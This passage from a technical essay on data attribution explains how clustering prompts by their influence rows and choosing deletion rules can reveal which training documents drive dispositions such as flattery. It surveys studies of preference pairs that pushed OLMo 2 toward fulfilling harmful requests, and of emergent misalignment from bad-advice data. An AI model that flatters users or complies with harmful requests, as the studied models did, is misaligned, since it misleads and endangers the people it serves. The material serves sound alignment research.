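Even with normalized rows, a pattern's share of the energy doesn't show how much it affects behavior. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) decomposed a table for a three-million-parameter language model. The rows are the model's 16 attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The columns are tokens in the training data, and each entry describes how a head responds when a token gets more weight. The second-largest pattern separated the induction circuit, the heads that detect and continue repeated sequences, from the rest of the model. The pattern was clearer when Wang and Murfet standardized the values for each head, a step similar to row normalization.

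They then changed the weight of the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and trained four new models at each setting. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Weights of two and four made it form sooner, and the models with a weight of four often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Dropping this pattern because it was not the largest would have been a mistake. But the experiment examined the internals of a tiny model, not its answers to prompts, so it doesn't show how often small patterns matter for a disposition.

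Rosser found a similar mismatch by adding atoms to a model's parameters. An atom for bulleted lists, with a coherence of only 0.10, raised the share of replies with bullets from 33% to 94%. An atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.65 but raised the share of such answers only from 39% to 51%.

### Prompts for a disposition

The energy shares above come from photographs of different objects and from single tokens in children's stories, not from prompts for one disposition. There is little reason to expect a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck to depend on the same training images. Two requests for feedback on a poem have much more in common, so an influence matrix for flattery might well need fewer patterns. Paulo and colleagues found transfer between question categories, which suggests a strong common pattern for emergent misalignment, at least when all the training data is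 bad advice on a single subject. But no one seems to have published the singular values of an influence matrix for a disposition, so the number of patterns remains unknown.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) has what is probably the closest table to an influence matrix for a behavior of this kind, built to study what a language model had learned from preference training. Its rows are user prompts and its columns are preference pairs. Each entry is the cosine between the change in the model's activations on a prompt and the difference in activations between the two replies in a pair. Cosines ignore the length of both vectors, so prompts with large changes can't dominate the table. The table contains blocks of positive and negative entries, including some pairs that match a change toward compliance with harmful requests and others that oppose it. However, Xiao and Aranguri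 grouped the rows and columns instead of computing singular values, and the entries are similarities, not influences.

*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of music generation, comes closer to the necessary calculation. It scores 30,000 ten-second training segments for their influence on 480 generated pieces, made from eight prompts in each of 12 genres with five random seeds per prompt. It standardizes the scores for each piece, because their mean and scale differ between pieces, and then splits every score into three parts. The global part is the training segment's average over all pieces, the group part is the difference between its average over a group of pieces and that global average, and the specific part is the remainder for each piece. It then measures each part's share of the total variance. Applied to the invented example without standardization, the same split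 would assign 21% to the global part, 79% to the difference between feedback and disputes, and nothing to individual prompts.

A researcher could first check flattery prompts without any replays. The prompt gradients are available once training ends, and their lengths and dot products show how uneven the rows are likely to be and how many directions the prompts cover. They can't show how strongly the training documents act along each direction. Measuring that would take one replay for the average and a few more for the largest contrasts, chosen after scaling the gradients to equal length. Exact rows for a random sample of prompts would then show how much the average and these contrasts miss.

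## Grouping prompts by the training data they share

With exact rows for a sample of prompts, a researcher can also group the prompts by the documents that affect them. In the invented example, P1 and P2 have the same row, (2, 6, 4, 0, 0), so the cosine between their rows is 1. P3 and P4 share a different row, whose cosine with the P1 and P2 row is −32/56, or about −0.57. Grouping by cosine therefore puts P1 and P2 in one group and P3 and P4 in another, without anyone having to read the prompts. Averaging within each group gives every document two scores, such as 6 and −6 for document B.

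Grouping is a restricted form of low-rank summary. Replacing every row with its group's average leaves a table with at most one pattern per group, so g groups never keep more energy than the best g singular patterns. But groups are easier to work with, because a person can read the prompts in a group and a single replay gives every document's average influence on those prompts.

Grouping is limited because each prompt belongs to only one group. Suppose a fifth prompt asks for feedback on an essay that contains a factual error, and its gradient is (½, ½). Its row is then (2, 0, 2, 2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.46 with each of the other four rows. An algorithm has to put this prompt in one of the two groups. The group's average influence for document B would be 4 if the prompt joined the feedback prompts and −4 if it joined the disputes, although B has no influence on the new prompt. The common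 and contrast patterns describe the new prompt's row exactly, with a weight of 1 on the common scores and 0 on the contrast scores.

### Clustering the rows

The method is older than its use on language models. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 test images by the rows of training-image weights that they had fitted to their retrained classifiers. They first turned the distance between two rows a and b into a similarity,

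K(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 as the rows move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. These similarities link the images into a network, and spectral clustering divides the network so as to cut as little similarity as possible. It uses a matrix called the Laplacian, which has each image's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and minus the pairwise similarities everywhere else. The Laplacian's eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues assign nearly equal numbers to strongly linked images, so the first k eigenvectors give each image k useful coordinates. An algorithm called k-means then forms k groups by repeatedly assigning each image to the nearest of k centers and moving each center to the mean of its images.

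If the four prompts' rows are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two rows is 2 minus twice their cosine. This squared distance is 0 within a group and 3.14 between groups, so with σ = 1 the similarities are 1 and 0.21. The two eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are the common and contrast patterns again. P1 and P2 therefore get the coordinates (1, 1) and P3 and P4 get (1, −1), so k-means has only two distinct points to separate.

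This kind of clustering doesn't distinguish opposed prompts from unrelated ones. For rows of length 1, the similarity is 0.14 if the rows are exact opposites and 0.37 if they are at right angles, so in either case the two prompts may well end up in separate groups. To tell whether averaging cancels effects or only dilutes them, a researcher needs the signed cosine between the groups' average rows.

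Ilyas and colleagues set the number of groups to 100. The images in each group they published shared clear visual features, but they clustered each class separately and showed the tightest groups, so these examples are little evidence about the looser ones. Many images seem to fit no large group. When Ilyas and colleagues applied principal component analysis (singular value decomposition after subtracting the average row) to the rows of the 50,000 training images, the 500 largest components accounted for only about half of the variation. Dividing those images into 100 groups would therefore account for less than half, although some of the remainder may be estimation error.

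Ilyas and colleagues also tested the components by retraining. Each component assigns a positive or negative number to every training image and has a set of test images at its positive end and another at its negative end. For each of three components picked at random from the top 50, they removed the training images with the most positive numbers and retrained. They then measured the classifiers' margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong one. The margin fell on the 100 test images at the positive end and rose on the 100 at the negative end. Removing the training images with the most negative numbers had the reverse effect. The average margin over the whole test set barely changed.

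This is retraining evidence that an average can conceal opposing effects of a set of training images, but it doesn't show that any single image has opposing effects. If one image has influences of 5 and 0 on the two groups and another has 0 and −5, the pair has opposing effects although neither image does. The small change in the overall average is also weak evidence of cancellation, because each group was only 1% of the test set and even a large effect on one group would hardly have changed the average. In some components, the images at the two ends share a feature but belong to different classes, and the model can predict only one class for each image. In others, the images share a class and differ in a feature, which is closer to two kinds of prompt for one disposition.

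### Clustering short vectors instead of long rows

Rows for a large corpus take a lot of computation to produce and compare. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) replaced each row with a short vector. They wanted to find groups of test examples on which a model often fails and is "wrong for the same reason". They took this to mean that the same training examples influence the predictions in the same way.

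Their method, InfEmbed, starts from the classical influence formula. It approximates the inverse curvature H⁻¹ by M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, where the columns of M are a limited number of directions in parameter space and the diagonal matrix λ contains the curvature along each. Every example z, from the training set or the test set, then gets the short vector

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The dot product of a training example's vector and a test example's vector approximates the training example's influence on the test example, up to sign. Wang and colleagues usually kept 100 directions, so each test example has a vector of 100 numbers instead of one number per training example. They clustered the test examples' vectors with k-means.

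Short vectors that lie close together guarantee similar rows. For training example t, the entries in the rows of test examples z₁ and z₂ differ by μ(t) · [μ(z₁) − μ(z₂)]. The square of a dot product is at most the product of the squared lengths, so summing over all training examples gives

‖row₁ − row₂‖² ≤ C ‖μ(z₁) − μ(z₂)‖²

where C is the sum of the squared lengths of the training examples' vectors. The converse is false. Suppose every training example's short vector has the form (x, 0). Test examples with the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have identical rows, but k-means could easily separate them. InfEmbed can therefore split prompts that depend on the same documents, and a researcher should compare the groups' average rows before treating them as different.

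When a model performs poorly on a group of test examples, Wang and colleagues apply ordinary averaging within that group, adding up the examples' short vectors to find the training examples that most harm performance on the group as a whole.

One benchmark contained 1,235 models with errors that other researchers had planted. The score was the share of a discovered group's top ten examples that belonged to the true group. InfEmbed beat the previous best method, Domino, in eight of nine comparisons. The gap was largest on natural images when one kind of image was rare in training (0.65 against 0.40). On a second benchmark, of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. But its false discovery rate was higher, at 0.15 against 0.07, so the groups it finds need checking before anyone acts on them.

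Their other tests used ordinary datasets. For a language model that sorted news stories into four topics with 93% accuracy, they asked for 25 groups. Nine of these had very low accuracy and together contained 452 stories, of which the model got only 3% right. By that count, the nine groups contain roughly 92% of the model's 475 errors. This is less impressive than it sounds. If only the last layer of a classifier counts, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

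[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (x · x′)

where y marks the correct class, p is the list of predicted probabilities and x is the example's activation vector in that layer. The first factor is large for examples with the same correct class and the same wrong prediction. Four topics allow twelve kinds of mistake, so a simple table of true against predicted topics might have produced much the same groups.

An image classifier with 1,000 classes provides better evidence that clustering is useful. One group contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. The training images most harmful to that group came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. Grouping the errors by true class or by the overall subject of the images would not have put them together.

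In another test, Wang and colleagues added an artificial mark to every training X-ray of one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. The model then often failed on test X-rays from that age group, and the method found this failure for all three kinds of mark they tried. About 80% of the most harmful training examples carried the mark. Because every training X-ray from that age group had it, the percentage alone doesn't show whether the harm came from the mark or from age. But training examples of the correct class normally help, so the mark probably caused the harm.

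### Prompts on which two training methods differ

Comparing rows can also reveal differences that don't show up in behavior. For example, two models could flatter equally often on every prompt, but because of different training documents. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, developed a method for finding such cases when the models are trained on the same data with different training methods.

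They estimate a row for every test example under each method and scale all rows to a length of 1. If a and b are one example's rows under the first and second methods, they subtract from a the part that points along b:

residual = a − (a · b) b

Suppose there are two training documents, and a prompt's row is (0.6, 0.8) under the first method and (1, 0) under the second. The residual is (0, 0.8). The second document influences this prompt only under the first method. Shah and colleagues then find the principal components of all the residuals. They check that each component accounts for much more of the first method's rows than of the second's, and collect the test examples whose residuals align with it best. Most test examples end up in no group, so prompts aren't forced into groups where they don't belong.

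In one comparison, Shah and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). They trained 120,000 models by each method to estimate the rows. One component picked out salamanders with yellow spots on black skin. They guessed that models trained with augmentation relied on the spots, and tested this by adding faint yellow dots to all the test images. The average confidence in "salamander" rose by 14% for models trained with augmentation and by 2% for those trained without it.

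They also repeated the analysis using only test images for which both methods usually gave the same prediction. In five of the six cases, the new component had a cosine of at least 0.977 with the original, and in the sixth the cosine was 0.74. The differences in training data therefore did not come from images on which the models disagreed. The models' confidence may still have differed, though, because models can predict the same class without having equal log-odds.

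These rows were fairly stable. In a comparison of bird classifiers with and without pretraining, estimates from 5,000 models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with estimates from 50,000.

### Groups in language-model data

Grouping prompts is useful only if the prompts in each group share training data, and in language models, whether they do depends on the kind of prompt. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) reports influence scores for documents from 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A document often had a similar influence on different questions within the same mathematical reasoning task. For factual questions, the models relied mostly on different documents for each question. Requests for feedback might therefore share more documents than factual disputes do,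 because each dispute concerns a different fact. A clustering algorithm would still sort the disputes into the requested number of groups, even if the disputes in each group shared little training data.

Xiao and Aranguri studied a later stage of training, the preference training of OLMo 2 7B. Their table of cosines compares user prompts with pairs of accepted and rejected replies from that training. For each row, they gave a real user's prompt to the model before and after preference training. They fed both replies through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted the average for the earlier model's reply from the average for the later model's, which gave a direction for how the reply changed. For each column, they did the same with a preference pair, subtracting the rejected reply's average from the accepted reply's.

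They then rearranged the rows and columns with Ward's method. It begins with every row in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least to the total squared distance between rows and their group averages. For groups of n₁ and n₂ rows, a merger adds

[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (squared distance between the two averages)

In the invented example, merging P1 with P2 adds nothing, and neither does merging P3 with P4. Merging the two resulting groups adds 1 × 176, which equals the energy of the contrast pattern. Xiao and Aranguri applied the procedure separately to the rows and columns, so that related prompts and related pairs form visible blocks.

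The main example used 350 random prompts and 350 random preference pairs, excluding any prompt or pair that had no cosine above 0.4. In one block, the model had started to bold section titles in its responses to the prompts, and the pairs favored that formatting. Another block linked short greetings to pairs that favored longer replies. A third contained harmful requests, often with detailed instructions, which the earlier model had refused and the later one had fulfilled.

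The third group of prompts matched two sets of training pairs. In one set, where the accepted reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused, the pairs had positive cosines with the prompts. In the other set, the accepted reply refused, and the cosines were negative. The training data therefore pushed the model in opposite directions on the same kind of request, and the model had moved toward compliance.

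In each of these real-world pairs, one document has a positive effect on every prompt in the group and the other has a negative effect, as two documents with columns of (2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, −2, −2) would. This differs from document B, whose own column cancels. Both example columns have a cancellation ratio of 1, so averaging over the prompts would keep the difference between them, but averaging the two documents together would lose it.

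The entries are only similarities, so a pair could also match a change closely but have had little effect, for instance if the model already preferred the accepted reply. Retraining gives more direct evidence that pairs of the first kind contributed to harmful compliance, but Xiao and Aranguri chose which pairs to remove using a separate vector for that behavior, not a block from the table.

They used new prompts or new replies to check whether the changes in behavior were real. On 16 greetings, the average reply grew from about 20 tokens to 34. On 500 random user prompts, the number of bold-text markers per reply rose from 1.1 to 6.1. When they repeated the clustering for OLMo 3, they found a group of harmful roleplay requests and sampled 50 new replies to each request from both models. The share of harmful replies rose from 39.3% before preference training to 70.0% after. These checks confirm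 that the groups correspond to changes in the model, but they don't test whether the matching pairs caused those changes.

### Shared wording and answer format

A group may reflect how the prompts are written instead of the disposition they are meant to measure. One reason is that the factor x · x′ in the formula for the last layer is large whenever two prompts produce similar activations, and a shared template can make activations similar as easily as a shared kind of flattery can.

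Answer format can have an even larger effect. In a two-option question, the log-odds of answering A are (w_A − w_B) · x, where w_A and w_B are the last-layer parameters for the answers "A" and "B" and x is the activation vector they multiply. These are also the log-odds of flattery if A is the flattering answer, and the sign is reversed if B is. For two questions with activations x and x′, the gradients of the log-odds of flattery with respect to these parameters have a dot product of 2(x · x′) if the flattering answer has the same letter in both and −2(x · x′) if it doesn't. Questions with the same layout usually have similar activations, so the algorithm may just group them by the letter of the flattering answer.

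Such groups would be real. A document that teaches the model to answer "A" raises measured flattery on half the questions and lowers it on the other half, so its average influence is near zero. That average is correct in this case, because the document doesn't affect flattery itself. *Playing Devil's Advocate* presents each question in both orders for this reason, and averaging each question's two rows before clustering would remove the effect. Averaging all the questions at once would also remove any differences between kinds of flattery.

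To test whether wording determines the groups, a researcher can write feedback requests and disputes from the same set of templates, cluster them by their rows, and see whether the groups follow the kind of request or the template. The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings agree. To calculate it, the researcher counts the pairs of prompts that both groupings put together, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. In the invented example, the groups based on training data score 1 against the division into feedback and disputes. They score −0.5 against the division by topic, because no pair of prompts is together in both groupings.

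Clustering the prompts by ordinary text similarity is also a useful comparison. If it produces the same groups, the influence matrix was not needed to find them, although it still shows which documents act on each group. Similarity can miss some groups, however. For example, a measure of visual similarity would probably have missed the group of snakes and clocks.

### The number of groups

Every algorithm leaves the user a choice that affects the number of groups. In k-means the user sets the number directly, while in Ward's method the user decides when to stop merging groups. Wang and colleagues also offer a version that keeps splitting groups until it finds one that satisfies a rule, such as at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy. With this rule, they found 25 groups among 5,000 test images. A rule for flattery could require at least 25 prompts and a flattery rate above 80%. Such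 a rule is easier to justify than an arbitrary number of groups, but the result still depends on the thresholds.

The choice of clustering algorithm seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found 91% of the planted weaknesses in their synthetic images with k-means, and 92% and 89% with two other methods.

Squared distance within groups is a poor guide to how many groups to use, since it falls to zero when every prompt has its own group. A better test is to cluster the prompts using half of the documents, then predict each prompt's influences for the other half from the other prompts in its group. Suppose the first half is documents A and B, and the second is C, D and E. P1's row for the second half is (4, 0, 0). With two groups, the prediction comes from P2 alone and is exact. With one group, the prediction is the average of P2, P3 and P4, which is (1.33, 2.67, 0), and its squared error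 is 89% of the row's sum of squares. With four groups, P1 has no other prompt in its group to predict it from.

Shuffling each document's influences among the prompts provides a baseline. It preserves the sizes of the document's effects but removes any tendency for different documents to affect the same prompts alike. If the groups in the shuffled table are nearly as tight as the real ones, the real groups are not evidence of shared training data. The rows of both tables should be scaled to equal length, because prompts with short rows would otherwise form a group just by lying close together near zero.

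Clustering the prompts separately on two halves of the documents tests whether the groups are stable. In the example, both halves give the same groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 1. But the cosine between the groups is −0.8 in the half with A and B, and 0 in the half with C, D and E. Several documents therefore support the division into feedback and disputes, but the opposition between the two groups depends on document B alone. A researcher who reported only the agreement between groupings would miss that dependence.

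The random split should keep near-duplicate documents in the same half, or the two halves' clusterings will agree too easily. Even then, both halves use the same prompt gradients and curvature approximation, so repeating the clustering on a model trained with another seed is a useful further check.

### Labels

A stable group still needs a description, and people usually write one by reading the prompts. Xiao and Aranguri drew eight new samples of 500 prompts and 500 pairs and reviewed the tables by hand. They found the same formatting, verbosity and harmful-compliance groups, but they already knew what to look for. They also note that the groups may have other features. They don't claim that clustering alone would have identified the behavior they studied, in which adding a harmless formatting instruction makes the model comply with a harmful request. The harmful-compliance group contained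 some requests with such an instruction and some ordinary harmful requests, so a reader could easily have labeled it "harmful requests" and missed the formatting instruction's effect.

Shah and colleagues tested their labels with experiments, as with the yellow dots. In the comparison of bird classifiers, one group of land birds had human faces in the background. Software that matches images with words produced descriptions of this group that included "florists" and "faces". Adding faces to other images raised the pretrained models' confidence that a bird was a land bird, but had little effect on models trained from scratch. This is evidence that the pretrained models use faces as a feature, which the descriptions alone could not establish.

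The same approach would work for prompts. After labeling a group "feedback", a researcher can write new feedback requests and new disputes that open with the same words, compute a row for each new prompt, and find the group whose average row is most similar to it. If the label is right, the feedback requests should match the original group and the disputes should not. Someone else should write the new prompts from the label alone, so that the researcher doesn't copy wording the original prompts happened to share.

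## Whether per-prompt information improves changes to the training data

A developer who has sorted the prompts into feedback requests and disputes still has to choose which documents to delete. The usual rule is to delete those with the highest average influence. Other rules use more of each document's column, and they don't always pick the same documents.

### Rules for combining a column

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants less flattery and will delete two of the five documents, starting with the highest score.

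| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | two of A, C and D |
| Maximum over prompts | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | B, then C or D |
| Maximum over group means | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | B, then C or D |
| Minimum over group means | 2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, then C, D or E |

The two maximum rules agree here only because the prompts within each group have identical rows, and estimation error would make them differ. If document E's estimated influences on 100 prompts are independent errors with standard deviation σ, the largest will be about 2.5σ. With two groups of 50 prompts, the larger group mean will average only 0.08σ. A maximum over single prompts therefore favors documents with noisy estimates.

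Both maximum rules also leave out negative effects. B would still score 6 if its influence on each dispute were −60. Deleting B and C lowers the log-odds of flattery by 10 on feedback but raises them by 6 on disputes, so the average falls by only 2. Deleting any two of A, C and D lowers the average by 4.

To first order, deleting a set of documents lowers the average over prompts by the sum of their average influences. For any number of deletions, removing the documents with the highest average influences therefore gives the largest predicted drop. Per-prompt information can help only if the developer cares about more than the average, or if the estimated average influences poorly predict the effects of deletion.

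A developer who does care about more can set a limit on harm. Let S be the set of deleted documents and Ȳ_gi the mean influence of document i on group g. The developer looks for the largest drop in the average for which, in every group,

−Σ_{i in S} Ȳ_gi ≤ t

where t is the largest rise the developer will accept. With t = 0 and two deletions, every pair that includes B breaks the limit, because the disputes rise by at least 2. The pairs from A, C and D all satisfy it and tie at an average drop of 4. If the developer breaks the tie by the group that improves least, C and D win, since deleting them lowers both groups by 4. The minimum rule in the table can't find this pair, because C and D each score 0 on their own.

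The limit applies to the whole set, so it doesn't rule out any single document. Deleting A, B and D together lowers feedback by 8 and leaves the disputes unchanged.

### Rules tested by retraining

Most published comparisons of such rules concern data to train on, not data to delete. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for training examples that would help with at least one part of a benchmark. They averaged the gradients of the test examples within each subtask, such as a school subject or a language, and scored each training example by its highest similarity to any of these averages. One benchmark had 57 subtasks with five examples each. Another had one example for each of nine languages, so the score there was a maximum over individual prompts. Training on the 5% of examples with the highest scores often worked better than training on all of them, but this comparison doesn't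 isolate the effect of taking the maximum from the rest of the method.

In *ICONS*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025) directly compared rules for combining influence scores across benchmarks. They averaged influence within each of ten benchmarks, then combined the ten scores by different rules to choose 20% of 665,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images. The table shows performance after retraining on the chosen examples, as a percentage of performance after training on all the data.

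| Rule | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.8% |
| Maximum over benchmarks | 96.1% |
| Sum over benchmarks | 96.4% |
| Each benchmark picks in turn | 96.7% |
| Sum of standardized scores | 96.8% |
| Best rank on any benchmark | 97.1% |
| Votes | 98.6% |

Under the voting rule, an example gets one vote for each benchmark on which it ranks in the top 20%. The best-rank rule resembles the one in *STRIDE*.

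By the first-order argument, the sum should have done best, because the outcome is itself an average. Wu and colleagues attribute its weaker result to differences in the scale of the scores, whose standard deviation was 6.5 times as large on one benchmark as on another. But standardizing the scores gained only 0.4 points, so scale can't be the whole explanation. The scores may rank examples well without predicting how much each one helps. If so, a vote discards little reliable information.

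Voting doesn't solve the problem of document B. If the top two documents for each group in the invented example get a vote, A, B, C and D get one vote each, and B's −6 on disputes counts the same as a zero.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, also got better results without averaging. In pilot experiments on single tasks, the best method selected the highest-scoring training example for each test query in turn. To choose one dataset for several tasks, they gave each example its highest score on any of a task's queries, then selected the top example for each task in turn. This worked better than averaging the scores across tasks.

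The outcomes in these comparisons of selection rules are noisy. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), retraining on the same selected examples changed accuracy on a set of school math problems by up to 8.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. An average over ten benchmarks should vary less, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two rules is still weak evidence that one is better.

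Among studies of deleting training data, Vitel and Chhabra's *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) comes closest to the argument about cancellation. They point out that opposing influences can cancel when a method averages over test examples and model layers. They planted errors in eight language-understanding datasets, deleted the 30% of training examples that scored as most harmful, and retrained with ten random seeds. Instead of averaging, they tried summing ranks and a form of voting in which each test example and layer gives k votes to the most harmful training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on.

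On Mistral 7B, voting beat the mean on most datasets for two influence methods but did worse for a third method. On Llama 3.2 1B, no influence method using the mean beat random deletion. Part of the gain from voting may be unrelated to cancellation between prompts, because the new rules also combine layers differently and skip test examples that the model got wrong. A planted error probably does harm on most test examples, so averaging over them would cancel little of its effect.

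### An averaged vector against a bank of vectors

The closest test on a disposition, by Xiao and Aranguri, uses similarities between activations instead of influences. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which after preference training complies with some harmful requests if a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, follows them. They generated 8,000 requests and kept 150 on which the model complied only after preference training and only with the extra instruction. They computed one vector for each request, representing the change in the model's reply, and one for each of the 378,341 preference pairs, representing the difference between the pair's two replies.

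They scored the pairs in two ways. One score is the cosine between a pair's vector d and the average v̄ of the 150 request vectors. The other, which they call a vector bank, is the largest of the 150 separate cosines. Writing out the first score shows how closely the two are related:

cos(d, v̄) = (1/150) Σⱼ (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖v̄‖) cos(d, vⱼ)

The average vector therefore ranks pairs by a weighted mean of the same 150 numbers from which the bank takes the maximum.

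For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri either removed the top pairs or switched their labels, so that the preferred reply became the rejected one, and then repeated the preference training. They sampled 100 replies to each of 120 requests of the same type from real users and counted the harmful replies. When the training data was left unchanged, 7.63% of the replies were harmful.

| Change to the data | Average vector | Bank maximum | Random pairs |
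|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 5.13% | 4.98% | 6.78% |
| Remove 12,000 | 3.30% | 5.86% | 8.18% |
| Remove 30,000 | 2.86% | 4.52% | 6.67% |
| Switch 3,000 | 6.38% | 6.52% | 7.68% |
| Switch 12,000 | 6.33% | 6.34% | 5.16% |
| Switch 30,000 | 1.66% | 1.77% | 4.96% |
| Remove four source models | 2.33% | 1.17% | |

The average did better when Xiao and Aranguri removed 12,000 or 30,000 pairs, and the two scores were about equal for switching. The bank did better by 0.15 points when they removed 3,000 pairs and by 1.16 points in the last row. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's accepted replies appeared among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair with a reply from the four models with the highest shares.

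Xiao and Aranguri note that the maximum captures pairs that strongly match any single instance of the behavior. That may be why it found a better set of source models, but the evidence is weak. The two lists of four share three models. The average vector's list adds Gemma-2-9B and the bank's adds GPT-4o, so the difference between 2.33% and 1.17% comes from one source model. GPT-4o made the bank's list with 1.16% of its accepted replies among the top 3,000, compared with the 0.8% that an even spread would give. Removing the models on either list also removes about a quarter of the dataset or more, and the comparison doesn't test removing four source models picked at random.

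Chance may explain much of the rest. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test requests but not between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, which have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If that is typical of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The gap between the scores is then about 2.2 standard deviations for 12,000 removed pairs, 1.4 for 30,000, and 1 for the source models. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and rates near zero may vary less. Still, only the gap at 12,000 looks hard to explain by chance.

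There is also a good reason for the bank to do worse at removal. It scores each pair by the pair's highest cosine with any of its 150 vectors, so a pair with one cosine of 0.4 and 149 of −0.1 outranks a pair with 150 cosines of 0.3. Removing the higher-ranked pair would take out training that mostly opposes the behavior. Xiao and Aranguri report that the bank's scores were all positive, whereas the average vector's scores centered on zero. The average vector's lowest score, −0.63, went to a pair that favored refusing over writing insults, and even that pair must have had a positive cosine with at least one of the 150 vectors.

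The experiment was a limited test of per-prompt information, however. All 150 requests met the same narrow criteria, so there may have been few opposing effects to find. Xiao and Aranguri also report only the overall rate, for which the mean is the natural score. Their results don't show whether the bank helped on requests that the average vector missed.

A limit on harm would also need rows for behaviors the developer wants to keep. On a test of needless refusals, removing the average vector's top 30,000 pairs raised the refusal rate from 6.8% to 9.2%. Removing 30,000 random pairs raised it to 8.8%, so most of this harm seems to come from having less data rather than from the choice of pairs.

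### Behaviors that survive filtering

Neither score will help if no identifiable set of documents produces the behavior. Researchers found signs that this is common when they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B in 2026. They took a version of the model from before instruction tuning and trained it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the instruction data. Then they tried to filter out behaviors that had become more frequent, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold text and refusing requests.

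They gave every training example one score per behavior, using an influence function, a linear probe, a comparison of activation changes, or a language model that rated each example. For each method, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, and later the top 25%, then retrained and tested the new model on 100 questions per behavior. Removing these examples was generally no better than removing the same number at random, and it was often worse. The exception was refusal, which fell when they removed the top examples and came back when they added such examples to a training set of coding problems.

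To check that the methods could work at all, the researchers tested them on misaligned behavior with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned replies 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
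| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model rating | 97% | 0% |

The influence function hardly beat random removal even here, so its failure on ordinary behaviors is weak evidence about where those behaviors come from. The failures of the probe and the language-model rating are stronger evidence. But bad financial advice is easy to tell apart from ordinary conversation, while a document's effect on a habit such as presenting both sides may be much harder to recognize from its text.

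### Opposing effects or diffuse causes

One explanation for these failures is that nearly every example contributes a little. Suppose the examples' average influences follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Removing a random tenth of N examples removes a total influence of 0.1Nμ. Removing the top tenth, with perfect scores, removes

0.1N(μ + 1.75s)

If s is a tenth of μ, perfect scores do only about 18% better than chance, and a noisy test could easily miss the difference. Fine-tuning might also bring out behaviors the model already had, in which case almost any set of examples would be enough.

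Several of the OLMo 3 results fit this explanation. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, also produced many of the behaviors. Removing the bold markers from the training examples did not reduce bold text in the model's answers. As the researchers removed more examples, the model's tendency to present both sides declined at about the same rate whether they chose the examples by the language model's ratings or at random.

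The researchers also gave the earlier model the start of a reply, cut off just before a behavior appeared, and let it continue. The model often showed the behavior anyway, so fine-tuning had probably not taught most of these habits. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, but filtering changed only refusal. That makes validating feelings, which is also the behavior closest to flattery, the most interesting failure.

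Opposing effects could also explain the failures, but only if the scores aren't exact average influences. Documents like B add nothing to the average, so deleting the documents with the highest exact averages should still reduce the behavior more than random deletion does. But the probe and the language-model ratings don't measure average influence. A language model might rate B highly because it contains lavish praise. If B were deleted for that reason, the trained model would flatter less in feedback and more in disputes, and its average flattery over all the questions might not change.

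The published averages don't show which of these explanations is right, because an unchanged average over 100 questions could mean that the behavior stayed the same on every question or that it rose on some and fell on others. Diffuse causes seem more likely for habits that coding problems alone can produce. The cause is less clear for the habit of validating feelings.

### The missing experiment

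A direct test would compare the effects of deleting two sets of documents, both with an average influence near zero. The first set would contain split documents, whose influence varies widely across prompts, and the second would contain flat documents, whose influence varies little. An average-based score treats the two sets alike. According to the influence matrix, deleting the flat set should change little, while deleting the split set should strengthen the behavior on some prompts and weaken it on others.

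The documents in the split set must share a pattern. Document B and a document with influences of −6, −6, 6 and 6 both have an average of 0 and a variance of 36, but deleting both should change nothing because their influences cancel on each prompt. The researcher could instead choose documents that all raise flattery in feedback and lower it in disputes, and put documents with the reverse pattern in a second set. Deleting the second set should have the opposite effect from deleting the first, which would be hard to explain as general damage from deleting data.

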